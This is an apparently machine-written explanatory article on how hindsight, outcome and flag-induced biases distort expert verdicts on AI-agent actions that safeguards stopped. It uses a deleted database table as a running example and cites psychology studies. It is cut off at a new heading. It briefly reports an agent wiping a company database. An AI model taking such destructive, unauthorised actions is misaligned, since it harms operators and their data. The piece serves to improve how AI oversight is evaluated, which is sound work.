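# Hindsight, outcome and flag-induced bias when experts judge stopped actions

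## What a stopped action is and why experts are asked to judge it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by itself, running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many operators place a safeguard between the agent and the systems it works on. The safeguard, which may be a rule, a classifier, a second model or a person, checks each proposed action and can stop it before it runs. When an action is stopped, nobody sees what it would have done, so operators who want to know whether the stop prevented harm ask experts to judge the action afterwards. The experts' answers can shift with what they know about the case, such as how a similar case ended, or simply that a safeguard flagged the action.

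Suppose a company asks a coding agent to free up space on a database server. The agent finds a large table called "customer_export_2024" that nobody has written to for eleven months, and proposes to delete it. A safeguard recognises the delete command and stops it. The next morning an engineer reads the alert, frees the space some other way and leaves the table alone. The table may have been a leftover copy, or a billing job may read it once a year. The engineer can narrow this down by searching the code for the table's name and looking for a backup. But the harm would also have depended on how soon somebody noticed the loss and whether they could restore the data, which nobody can observe because the table was never deleted.

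Deletions like this sometimes go through. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. A stopped action is one that an agent proposed and a safeguard prevented. Investigators of the Cursor incident can examine its outcome, but experts judging a stopped action have only a record of what was about to happen.

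Researchers can sometimes find out what a stopped action would have done by letting it run somewhere harmless. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built 32 phone applications whose backends record the effect of every action, so a payment to the wrong person can go through and the researchers can see which step sent it. They point out that production apps expose no such record. Few operators have a faithful copy of a live system on which to test every deletion that a safeguard stopped, so they ask a reviewer, an expert who judges afterwards whether the action would have caused harm. Several reviewers form a panel. Each reads a case file, which contains the task, the agent's earlier steps, the state of the system and the proposed action, and returns a verdict. The verdict is either a label, harmful or harmless, or a probability of harm.

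### From verdicts to a count of prevented harms

Verdicts matter because they feed a number that operators and vendors like to quote. A safeguard's log supplies the number of stops, the panel supplies the share that would have done harm, and the product is the safeguard's record of achievement:

prevented harms = number of stops × share of stops judged harmful

If a safeguard stopped 1,000 actions in a year and a panel judges 80 of a random sample of 200 to be harmful, the estimated share of harmful actions is 40%, or 400 actions. Each percentage point of overestimate adds ten harmless actions to that count.

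A small bias toward judging stopped actions harmful can greatly inflate the count of prevented harms, particularly when most stops are false alarms. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 stopped actions would have caused harm. If reviewers recognise all 100 but also judge one in ten of the 900 harmless actions harmful, they are right in 91% of cases but count 190 harmful actions instead of 100. This error makes the safeguard look more effective than it is, and the people who publish the figure may well be the people who built the safeguard.

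Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, illustrates how much the share of stopped actions judged dangerous can depend on the judge. Turan had a language model play three reviewers of different temperament and label the same 125 proposed agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. If all 125 actions had been stopped, the pragmatic reviewer would have judged 38 of them dangerous and the cautious one 80. Because the reviewers were simulated, the gap shows how sensitive the count is to the judge but doesn't measure how much human experts differ.

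### Likelihood, severity and justification

"Was this action harmful?" can mean at least three things, and a review that does not separate them will get a mixture of answers.

Likelihood is how probable it was that the action would have caused harm if it had not been stopped. In the case of the table, that depends on whether anything still read it and whether a backup existed. Severity is how bad the harm would have been if the deletion had done damage, which could range from losing an afternoon's work to losing a year of customer records. Justification is whether stopping the action was right, given the information available to the safeguard at the time.

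Only the answer about likelihood belongs in the formula. Reviewers often find it easier to say whether a stop was justified, but a justified stop can still prevent nothing. Turan's figures treat letting through an action that the safeguard should have blocked as 50 times as bad as interrupting a person, so an interruption is justified when the chance of such a mistake exceeds 2%. If each of the 1,000 stopped actions in a log had a 3% chance of ending badly, a panel could correctly approve every stop, but the expected number of prevented harms would be 30.

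Zhang and colleagues found the same confusion in the data that developers use to train safeguards for phone agents. A single label, "unsafe", covers perceived risk, actual violations and the decision to step in, so even opening an app can be labelled unsafe. Their own scheme has one label for an action that itself commits a violation and another for an action that a safeguard may justifiably block. In their example, an agent transferring money to a contact selects the wrong recipient at step six. At step eight it presses "Send", which completes the transfer in some apps but only opens a confirmation screen in others. At step nine it presses "Confirm", which completes the transfer. A safeguard may justifiably block the agent from step six onwards, but only step nine itself commits a violation. If the agent kept trying, the safeguard stopped it at all three steps, and reviewers approved all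 three stops, the formula would count three prevented harms instead of one.

Different biases affect these answers. Hindsight bias means judging an outcome to have been more likely or more foreseeable because one knows that it happened, so it mainly distorts verdicts on likelihood. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff used the term "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. Outcome bias means rating the quality of a decision by how it turned out, even though the decision and the information behind it are the same, so it mainly affects verdicts on justification. No bias is named after severity, but a reviewer with no scale of their own will probably borrow one from the worst incident they have read about or from the safeguard's stated reason. Flag-induced bias can affect all three answers.

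### What a reviewer may know

The flag is the safeguard's mark that an action is dangerous, with or without a stated reason. Reviewers can reasonably take it into account, because a decent safeguard flags harmful actions more often than harmless ones. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of harm at 30% from the case file alone. If the safeguard is three times as likely to flag a harmful action as a harmless one, learning of the flag should raise that estimate to about 56%. Flag-induced bias is any change in the verdict that is caused by knowing about the flag and goes beyond what the flag adds as evidence, such as a rise to 80% in this case.

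For someone counting prevented harms, though, even the justified part of the change is awkward, because the panel is there to check the safeguard. If the experts base their verdicts partly on the flag, those verdicts are not fully independent evidence that the safeguard was right.

Knowing an outcome is the other obvious influence. A stopped action has no outcome, so any outcome reviewers have in mind comes from elsewhere. They may have read about the database that vanished in nine seconds, or heard from a colleague that another team deleted a similar table and lost a week to it. The case file may also include a later discovery, such as that the billing job did read the table. That discovery is good evidence of what the deletion would have done but poor evidence of whether the safeguard had enough information to predict it, so a reviewer who answers both questions in one sitting has to keep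 them separate.

The third thing reviewers know is that nothing bad happened. The company's database was fine the next morning and the customers noticed nothing. The lack of damage isn't evidence about the action, because the action never ran. It would count against a harmful verdict only if somebody had later approved the deletion and carried it out. A reviewer may still take it as a sign that the action didn't need to be stopped. That would make verdicts less severe, whereas a flag or a disaster elsewhere would make them more severe. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

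People who run reviews have three main tools against these influences. Blinding means keeping the outcome, the flag, or both from reviewers until they have recorded their verdicts. A decoy is an action the safeguard did not flag, mixed in with the stopped actions and shown in the same format so that reviewers cannot tell them apart. A control action is one whose true effect is known, for instance because somebody ran it in a test environment. Reviewers' verdicts on control actions show how often they are right.

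### How agent-safety studies of 2026 obtained human verdicts

Researchers who build safeguards for agents also need human verdicts, usually to train or score the safeguards. Their studies differ a good deal in what the judges can see.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, come closest to counting prevented harms. Their safeguard is unusual because it adds written rules to a coding agent's instructions and does not intercept anything. They ran 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Three reviewers sorted the 300 guarded runs by the effect of the rules and found 129 "safety gains", runs in which the rules prevented an abnormal action that occurred without them. The reviewers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

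The reviewers could compare guarded runs with unguarded ones, which most panels cannot do. But they also knew nearly everything that might bias their verdicts. They examined the changed files and the final state of the repository, and they could tell which runs had the safeguard because the added rules appeared in the record of each guarded run, as Dai and Wang acknowledge. The 129 gains fit well with the fall in abnormal runs from 207 of 300 to 80, but this is not an independent check, since the same three people labelled those runs under the same conditions.

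In Turan's much smaller study, one author assigned the reference labels for the 125 actions, judging 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 to be blocked. Turan discloses this and acknowledges that the labels are contestable, but does not state what information the labeller had, so a reader cannot tell whether the labeller already knew the safeguard's risk score. The paper also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, which measures agreement among the three simulated reviewers rather than among people.

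In other studies, reviewers could see the machine's judgment. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, asked three annotators to check 166 runs that an automatic evaluator had flagged as harmful, and showed them the evaluator's score and explanation. A majority of the annotators confirmed 79.5% of the flags (kappa 0.453). They were unanimous more often on whether the described actions had taken place (94.6% of runs) than on whether the behaviour was really harmful (81.2%), which suggests that harm is harder to judge even when the action has run and its effects are visible. For *DreamGuard* (2026), a language model drafted labels where the source data lacked reliable ones, and two people reviewed them, using the consequences of each action to decide where the danger began.

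Some studies limit more strictly what annotators see. The annotators for *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for phone agents, labelled each step from the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, without seeing any later state or the final outcome. In *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), people labelled 324 proposed actions using exactly the information the safeguard would get. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three annotators with security experience judged whether 200 requests were lawful or forbidden, without seeing any model's prediction or one another's labels. All three agreed on 186 requests, for a kappa of 0.91.

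None of these studies involved judging actions that a safeguard had stopped in live use. They show that researchers can withhold the outcome and the flag in practice, but do not yet do so routinely.

### Why agreement is not enough

Kappa measures how well reviewers agree with one another, not whether they are right about what an action would have done, yet studies of this kind tend to offer a high kappa as proof that their labels are sound. Suppose 30 of 100 stopped actions would have caused harm, and the safeguard gave a written reason for 60, including those 30. If all three reviewers find a written reason persuasive and call exactly those 60 actions harmful, they agree on every case and kappa is 1, but their count of prevented harms is twice what it should be. Kappa cannot reveal a mistake that all the reviewers share, whereas mistakes they make independently show up as disagreement,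 and a majority vote removes some of them.

Reviewers can come to share a mistake because they have seen the machine's verdict. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 between an AI judge and a human annotator who could see the judge's labels, and rightly does not treat it as a blind estimate of reliability.

How researchers settle disagreements can have a similar effect. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) studies a different problem, whether software overlooks AI models' attempts to use tools, but its appendix documents the mechanism unusually well. An annotator and an automatic classifier labelled 98 outputs and disagreed on 13. The researchers had only those 13 rechecked. Ten verdicts changed, all towards the classifier, and kappa rose from 0.713 to 0.936. The researchers then rejected this figure because rechecking only the disagreements could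 only raise agreement. They later sent all 15 items without a unanimous label to a new adjudicator, who did not see anyone else's labels and disagreed with the classifier on six.

According to the same appendix, the researchers stored at most 4,000 characters of each output, and ten of the 98 outputs reached that limit. Neither the classifier nor any annotator could see a tool call that came after the cut, so they could all wrongly agree that there was none. A panel judging the deleted table could make the same kind of error if its case file left out the yearly billing job.

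## How knowing the outcome raises the judged likelihood of harm

Reviewers who all know how a case ended can share a mistake, just as reviewers who all read the same incomplete case file can. Baruch Fischhoff ran three experiments with students in Israel to measure how much knowing the outcome changes people's estimates of likelihood. A medical journal later reprinted his 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). The students judged wars and therapy patients rather than deleted tables, but like a review panel, they had to estimate how probable each possible outcome was given the facts.

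### What one added sentence does to an estimate

Each student read a passage of about 150 words on an event that could have ended in four ways. One passage described the campaign that the British in India began against the Gurkas of Nepal in November 1814 and included reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The British troops suffered from the heat and cold, and their officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. The possible endings were a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. The other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two people in therapy. Fischhoff picked events that students could reason about but whose endings they were unlikely to know.

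He randomly assigned the students to five groups. The Before group read only the passage. The four After groups read the same passage with a sentence added at the end that reported one of the four outcomes as true. Each After group was given a different outcome, so three of the four read a false report. Every student then divided a total probability of 100% among the four outcomes, based on the information in the passage.

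The English-speaking students who judged the Gurka war gave these average estimates:

| Outcome | Before group | Group told that this outcome happened | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 |

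The rise for a British victory was the largest in the experiment, so the typical rise was smaller. Fischhoff ran six versions with about 370 students, which gave 24 comparisons between an After group and its Before group. The judged likelihood of the reported outcome rose in all 24, by 10.8 points on average and 3.6 points in the smallest case.

The false reports make this experiment useful. Students who read that the Gurkas had won found signs of a Gurka victory in the same passage where other students found signs of a British one. If Fischhoff had reported only true outcomes, a critic could have argued that the passages really did contain signs of what was coming and that the extra sentence helped students notice them.

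Learning the outcome raised the students' estimates without making most of them certain. Slightly over 70% of those in the After groups put the probability of the reported outcome above the Before group's average, but only 2.1% put it at 100%. Fischhoff's term "creeping determinism" fits this pattern, since the outcome came to seem more inevitable but not completely so. This makes the bias hard for anyone running a panel to spot, because a biased estimate of 57% looks as thoughtful as an unbiased one of 34%.

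### Working out the effect in odds

Percentage points are an awkward unit here because estimates near 0% or 100% can move much further in one direction than the other. Fischhoff therefore also converted the group averages into odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). Reporting an outcome multiplied its judged odds by 1.96 on average, ranging from 1.2 to 3.5 across the 24 comparisons.

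Suppose a reviewer who knows nothing about the outcome would put the chance of harm at 20%. The average effect would change that estimate as follows:

odds without the report = 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25

odds with the report = 0.25 × 1.96 = 0.49

probability with the report = 0.49 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 33%

Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability. It raises an estimate of 5% to about 9% and an estimate of 50% to about 66%.

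For reviewers of a stopped action, the closest equivalent to such a report is a later discovery in the case file or a story about a similar action that ended badly. Suppose a panel would give each of 1,000 stopped actions a 20% chance of harm, so that it would expect 200 prevented harms. If disaster stories raised the reviewers' estimates as much as Fischhoff's extra sentence raised his students' estimates, the panel would count about 330. A story about another company's table presumably raises estimates less than a report about the table in the case file, so 330 is better read as a pessimistic figure than as a forecast.

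The multiplier was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. In one version of the Atlanta passage, the Before group put the probability of an outcome at 11.2%, while the group that read it had happened put it at 30.6%, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. Hal Arkes and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1981 when they gave physicians a case history and told some of them the diagnosis in its first sentence. The bias appeared only for the two diagnoses that uninformed physicians considered least likely, where the informed groups were two to three times more likely to agree with the diagnosis they had read. This matters for safeguards because a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome would often consider the harms people worry about most, such as the loss of a year of customer records, improbable.

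### The facts change weight too

Fischhoff also asked his students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the passage had been to the outcome. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Hebrew-speaking students who knew no outcome rated it 4.28. Those who read of a British victory rated it 5.78, presumably because the officers' new caution now looked like the reason they won. Those who read of a Gurka victory rated it 4.11. Some facts kept their importance whatever the students had read, such as the governor-general's decision to deal with the Gurkas "once and for all".

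The same can easily happen with the deleted table. Nobody had written to it for eleven months, and an engineer who knows nothing more will probably take that as a sign that it was abandoned. If the engineer learns that a billing job reads the table once a year, the eleven months look like the quiet part of an annual cycle. That interpretation is correct here, but an engineer who has only heard about a billing failure at another company may reach it with much less reason.

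Written reasons are therefore a weak safeguard against hindsight bias. A reviewer who cites facts in the case file to explain a high estimate may be sincere, and the facts may be accurate, but the reviewer might have ranked them differently without knowing the outcome. In two of the six versions, Fischhoff asked students how much they had relied on the passage and on outside knowledge. The After groups reported relying less on the passage, so they may have drawn on general knowledge that suited the ending.

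### Asking people to set the outcome aside

Telling reviewers to disregard the outcome may do little to reduce the bias. Fischhoff asked 80 statistics students to read all four passages, each with an outcome attached, and answer as if they did not know what had happened. On average, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than the Before groups did. The gap in the first experiment was 10.8 points, and the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

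Fischhoff reused the Before groups from the first experiment, so some of the difference could come from comparing different classes of students. The results were also less uniform than in the first experiment. The estimated probability of the reported outcome rose in 13 of 16 comparisons, and two of the three exceptions came from the Gurka passage. Reporting a British victory, which had produced the largest rise in the first experiment, raised its estimated probability only from 29.4% to 29.8%. Fischhoff saw no explanation for this except chance.

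He then asked another 94 students to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. This time he ran informed and uninformed groups side by side. The informed students' guesses averaged 8.7 points higher than the uninformed students' and were higher for 14 of the 16 reported outcomes. A reviewer faces the same task when asked what the safeguard, or the engineer on duty, could have predicted from the information available at the time. Judging from this experiment, the reviewer will tend to credit them with some of the reviewer's own knowledge.

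People also misremember their own earlier views. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the students tried to recall their estimates. The recalled estimates were higher than the originals for events the students believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not. A reviewer's memory of being worried from the start is therefore not much use unless somebody wrote the worry down at the time.

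### Why the outcome is hard to remove

Fischhoff's preferred explanation was assimilation, meaning that when people learn an outcome, they immediately fit it together with everything else they know about the case and reinterpret the other facts to suit it. They do this so effortlessly that they do not notice it, and they lose their original understanding of the case. This would explain why telling reviewers to ignore the outcome has so little effect.

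Fischhoff also considered two other explanations. People may use the outcome as an anchor, starting from 100% because the event happened, then looking for reasons to go lower but stopping too soon. Or they may reason backwards. Someone who traces a failed billing run back to the deletion sees a single path, while someone who starts from the deletion sees that a colleague might have restored the backup or that the job might have used a different copy. Fischhoff compared reasoning backwards to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where one could have got lost on the way in.

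Later experiments suggest that hindsight bias depends a good deal on the story connecting the facts to the outcome. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) describes one by Yopchick and Kim, in which participants read about a fictional battle and judged how likely each side's victory would seem to someone who did not know the winner. Participants showed the usual bias when they learned who had won and also that the winners had better discipline. They showed none when the extra fact was irrelevant, such as the winners having begun by marching west. When the side with worse discipline had won, the bias reversed, and participants thought an uninformed reader would have found the actual result less likely. If people simply started at 100% and adjusted downwards, their estimates should have risen in all three situations.

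This suggests that reviewers may raise their estimates more after reading a post-mortem that explains why a similar deletion caused an outage than after learning only that it did. Repetition may add to the effect. Bernstein and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wood in which people showed more hindsight bias after receiving the correct answer three times than after receiving it once. Similarly, an incident that appears in the company's training slides, its safeguard documentation and the news could raise a reviewer's estimates more than one the reviewer read about once.

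A newer line of research treats the bias as a side effect of learning. In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) had 300 people estimate quantities such as the sugar content of foods. The participants then received numerical information, tried to recall their original estimates, and judged a new set of foods. Hindsight bias was closely associated with improvements in knowledge. The study followed up earlier work on country populations, in which people misremembered their estimates for some countries even when they had learned only the populations of others. In her dissertation, *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*, Kreis (2025) argues that the same updating improves later estimates and distorts the memory of earlier ones.

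The finding about other countries is the one that comes closest to a panel's situation. A reviewer who studies twenty incident reports may become better at judging the next deletion and, at the same time, worse at remembering how uncertain the last one looked. Still, sugar content has a correct value that anyone can look up, and the figures in such a study teach people something true about food. Three quarters of the reports in Fischhoff's first experiment were false, so his students' estimates rose even where there was nothing true to learn. (Whether a reviewer should ever revise an estimate in the light of an outcome is a separate question.)

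Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) concluded in *Hindsight Bias*, their overview of the field, that no single theory covers all these results. This is partly because researchers use one name for several effects. People may misremember their prediction, think that the outcome had to happen, or think that somebody could have foreseen it, and these effects may not shift in the same direction. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* measured all three. Participants' recalled expectations shifted towards the outcome, as usual, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after they learned it. So when a panel answers several questions about a case, the answers may show the bias in different directions, and some may not show it at all.

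### Has the finding held up?

Most of Fischhoff's groups had about 20 people or fewer, which is small by current standards. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat his work and classes one as a success and two as failures. The details of the three attempts make this record look better than the count alone does.

The successful study, by Chen and colleagues (2021), is also the largest of those whose size is known. It repeated the experiment in which people had to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found an average effect of d = 0.60. Cohen's d is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If answers are normally distributed, a d of 0.60 means the average informed person gives a higher estimate than about 73% of uninformed people.

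Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, reported no significant difference. Seda and colleagues repeated the same experiment as Chen and colleagues, with 431 people in Brazil and a preregistered plan, and concluded that Fischhoff's result has low replicability. Both papers also looked for a link with depressive symptoms, and a sentence FORRT quotes from Pinto is nearly identical to one in the abstract by Seda and colleagues. The two papers may well report overlapping work, in which case they should not be counted as separate failures to replicate.

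The studies also differ in statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. If Seda and colleagues split their participants evenly among one uninformed group and four informed ones, each comparison had about 86 people on each side. By a standard calculation, a comparison of that size would detect an effect of 0.60 about 97% of the time and an effect of 0.39 about 73% of the time. Correcting for multiple comparisons would lower the 73% further. With 890 people divided the same way, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.39 is about 96%. With 20 people on each side, as in many of Fischhoff's comparisons, it is only about 23%.

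So the Brazilian result is fairly strong evidence against an effect as large as 0.60 in that sample, but much weaker evidence against a modest one. When Seda and colleagues pooled all their comparisons, they found a small effect in the expected direction (d = 0.12). They report a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which excludes zero. But an ordinary confidence interval is centred on the estimate, and this one's midpoint is 0.22, so at least one of the three numbers may be wrong. The pooled analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it beforehand.

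Two meta-analyses put the average effect between these extremes. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and reported a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to a d of about 0.35. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a similar d of 0.39, with a confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42.

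How many percentage points the average effect of 0.39 represents depends on how widely experts' estimates vary. In a recent study of forensic risk ratings, described below, the standard deviation among people who did not know the outcome was 21 points for students and 25 for professionals. With that spread, the average effect is a shift of 8 to 10 points, close to what Fischhoff found in 1975.

A panel should probably expect a somewhat smaller hindsight effect than the average. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the height of a tower, than for real events and case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. A file on a stopped deletion is a case history, and its readers have a bad outcome in mind.

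### Warnings, instructions and experience

Reviewers' instructions can easily explain hindsight bias and ask reviewers to avoid it, but studies suggest that such warnings do little to reduce it. Fischhoff tried this in 1977 and the bias persisted, according to the dissertation *I knew it all along*. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he concludes that warning people has no discernible effect. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not, on the whole, report smaller effects than other studies.

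One recent result is more favorable to instructions to disregard the outcome. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, asked 52 first-year psychology students and 49 forensic professionals to read half a page about a young man who had killed his mother and had served his sentence. The description suggested a rather low risk of further violence. Participants rated his risk of reoffending, as of the day of his release, from 0 to 100. One group was told nothing more. Another learned that he had gone on to commit a violent offence. A third learned the same but was also told not to consider it, because nobody could have known it at the time.

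| Average risk rating | No outcome | Outcome given | Outcome given, with instruction to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57.4 | 78.5 | 63.9 |
| Professionals | 44.6 | 49.7 | 45.2 |

Among the students, knowing the outcome raised the rating by about 21 points, and the instruction removed most of the rise. The instruction seems to have worked much better than in Fischhoff's study, but only 16 students received it, and only 19 received the outcome without it. After adjusting for gender, Weber and colleagues estimated the remaining rise at 5.9 points with a standard error of 6.2, so their data don't rule out a remaining bias of 15 points.

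The instruction may also have worked by making the question clearer. Students who learned of the new offence without further guidance may have thought they were supposed to use it. Correcting that misunderstanding is easier than undoing a change in how they see the case. A review should therefore include such an instruction, which takes only one sentence, but the organiser should not rely on it to remove the bias.

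The professionals' results are more relevant to anyone assembling a panel of experts. Their ratings rose by only about five points, and Weber and colleagues suggest that their training may have taught them to resist the bias. About 85% of them reported knowing about cognitive bias in forensic work, against 37% of the students. But the adjusted estimate for the professionals, 5.0 points, has a standard error of 7.6. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 20, a range that includes the shift Fischhoff found. Weber and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, and subtracting one effect from the other gives a difference of about 17 points with a standard error of nearly 10, which is not enough to establish that the professionals were less biased than the students. The study is also limited because all participants judged the same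 case.

Other research on how experience affects hindsight bias has produced mixed results. LeBourgeois and colleagues (2007), cited by Weber and colleagues, found that psychiatrists with forensic training showed less hindsight bias than other psychiatrists. Guilbault and colleagues found no effect of expertise across the literature, and Knoll and Arkes (2017) found that expertise made the bias worse. An operator who recruits senior engineers may get better judgments about databases, but has no good reason to expect them to be immune to hindsight bias.

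### Arguing for the other outcome

A more promising remedy is to ask reviewers to describe how things could have ended differently. If knowing the outcome makes people overlook the alternatives, this should bring some of them back to mind. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tested the idea in 1977 with descriptions of scientific experiments, including an attempt to influence a hurricane with a chemical. People who knew a result thought it more likely to recur than people who had only considered it as a possibility. When the researchers made those who knew the result think about how the experiment could have turned out the other way, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

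The bias has replicated. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues repeated the first of these experiments with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40. The entry lists no replication of the remedy.

In 1988, Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. They told some of them which diagnosis was correct and asked what probabilities they would have assigned without knowing this. Some participants first had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be correct. Hindsight bias was less common among them than among participants who gave their estimates without listing reasons.

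This evidence seems to conflict with the finding by Guilbault and colleagues that attempts to reduce the bias did not lower it. However, their comparison covers many kinds of attempts, so it could miss a useful method among a larger number of useless ones. Blank and colleagues write that asking people to reason about alternatives has sometimes worked better than warnings, but that a sizeable reduction usually takes a lot of effort. The benefit may also fade. Weber and colleagues cite research in which biases gradually returned after an intervention unless the researchers repeated it, so a reviewer should do the exercise for every case file, not just once during training.

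For the deleted table, a reviewer would write one specific way the deletion could have caused harm and one specific way it could have caused none before giving a probability. The harmful story might be that the billing job reads the table in December and nobody notices the gap until customers complain. The harmless story might be that the table is a copy and the job reads the original. Asking only for the harmless story would risk replacing one bias with another. Arkes and colleagues avoided this by requiring a reason for every diagnosis.

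A reviewer probably needs to give only one reason on each side. Blank and colleagues cite work by Sanna and Schwarz showing that the difficulty of thinking of reasons can influence people regardless of how good the reasons are. A reviewer asked for ten ways the deletion could have been harmless, who can think of only three, may take the difficulty as a sign that harm was bound to follow.

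## How the outcome changes experts' verdicts on identical decisions

Knowing how a case ended can also change what reviewers think of the decision itself. Suppose an engineer works out a 2% chance that something still reads a table, and lets an agent delete it. If the December billing run then fails because it needed the table, colleagues may call the engineer careless even if they accept that the chance was only 2%. This outcome bias can affect a safeguard review wherever reviewers grade a decision, such as the agent's choice to propose a deletion or the safeguard's choice to stop it.

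### Judging a gamble by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, separated this effect from hindsight bias by telling people the probabilities of the outcomes. Baron and Hershey accepted that an outcome is sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle crashed can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly, because the people in charge may have known things that an outsider doesn't. But if the judge knows everything relevant that the decision maker knew, the outcome is no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

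In their first study, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to operate. Students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), where 0 meant that operating and not operating were equally good choices. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

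Each student rated both versions, which were placed far apart in the questionnaire. Rating both probably made the effect smaller, since many students said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, students rated the success higher in 44% of comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no, but as a group those seven rated decisions that turned out well higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, yet all four had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. A reviewer's statement that the outcome didn't influence their judgment is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

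Four more studies found the same bias. In one, raters read about a student who drew cards from two decks, winning $20 for each red card. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. Some raters read that the student had started with the unknown deck and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests the deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. Even so, 13 of the 14 raters who changed their minds after two wins became more willing to let the student choose for them, and 12 of the 15 who changed their minds after two losses became less willing.

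In the study closest to a stopped action, 40 students rated a man's choice between $200 and an 80% chance of $300 on a scale from −30 to 30. The man would learn the result of the gamble either way. When he gambled, the average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, it was 9.3 if the gamble would have won and 15.1 if it would have lost. Across four sets of gambles, the result of the rejected option shifted ratings by 5.0 points, compared with 9.9 points for the result of the chosen option.

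A safeguard that stops a deletion also declines a gamble, and reviewers may later learn how that gamble would have ended. This experiment suggests that they will think better of the stop if they learn that a billing job read the table. They will probably think worse of it if they learn that the table was an abandoned copy, even though the safeguard had the same information in both cases.

Baron and Hershey suspected that outcomes draw attention to the arguments that fit them, so that a patient's death in surgery makes the risk of death seem a stronger reason against operating. To test this, they asked students to rate the arguments on each side. The ratings supported the explanation for physicians' decisions about surgery, but not for patients' decisions or for decisions about diagnostic tests, so it is at best a partial explanation.

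### A larger test of the bypass case

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass scenario in a preregistered study with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. When the physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). These effects are larger than the original ones, although the different designs make the two studies hard to compare.

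The replication leaves little doubt that the outcome changes ratings, but it is less clear how much of the change is a mistake. Participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate the decision, which must have drawn their attention to the outcome. Most also thought they should take the outcome into account, with all four groups averaging above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). These participants were applying a standard that decision theorists reject, or perhaps understood "evaluate the decision" as a question about how things went.

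Only 44 participants said that the outcome definitely or probably should not count. Their average ratings were 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure (d = 0.64, confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). They were biased by their own standard, but the group is too small to measure the bias precisely. In a safeguard review, if a form asks only whether a stop was "a good decision", reviewers can interpret the question as including the outcome or excluding it. The form should ask whether the stop was right given the information available to the safeguard at the time. Judging from these 44 participants, this will remove some but not all of the outcome's effect.

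### The matched-twin design

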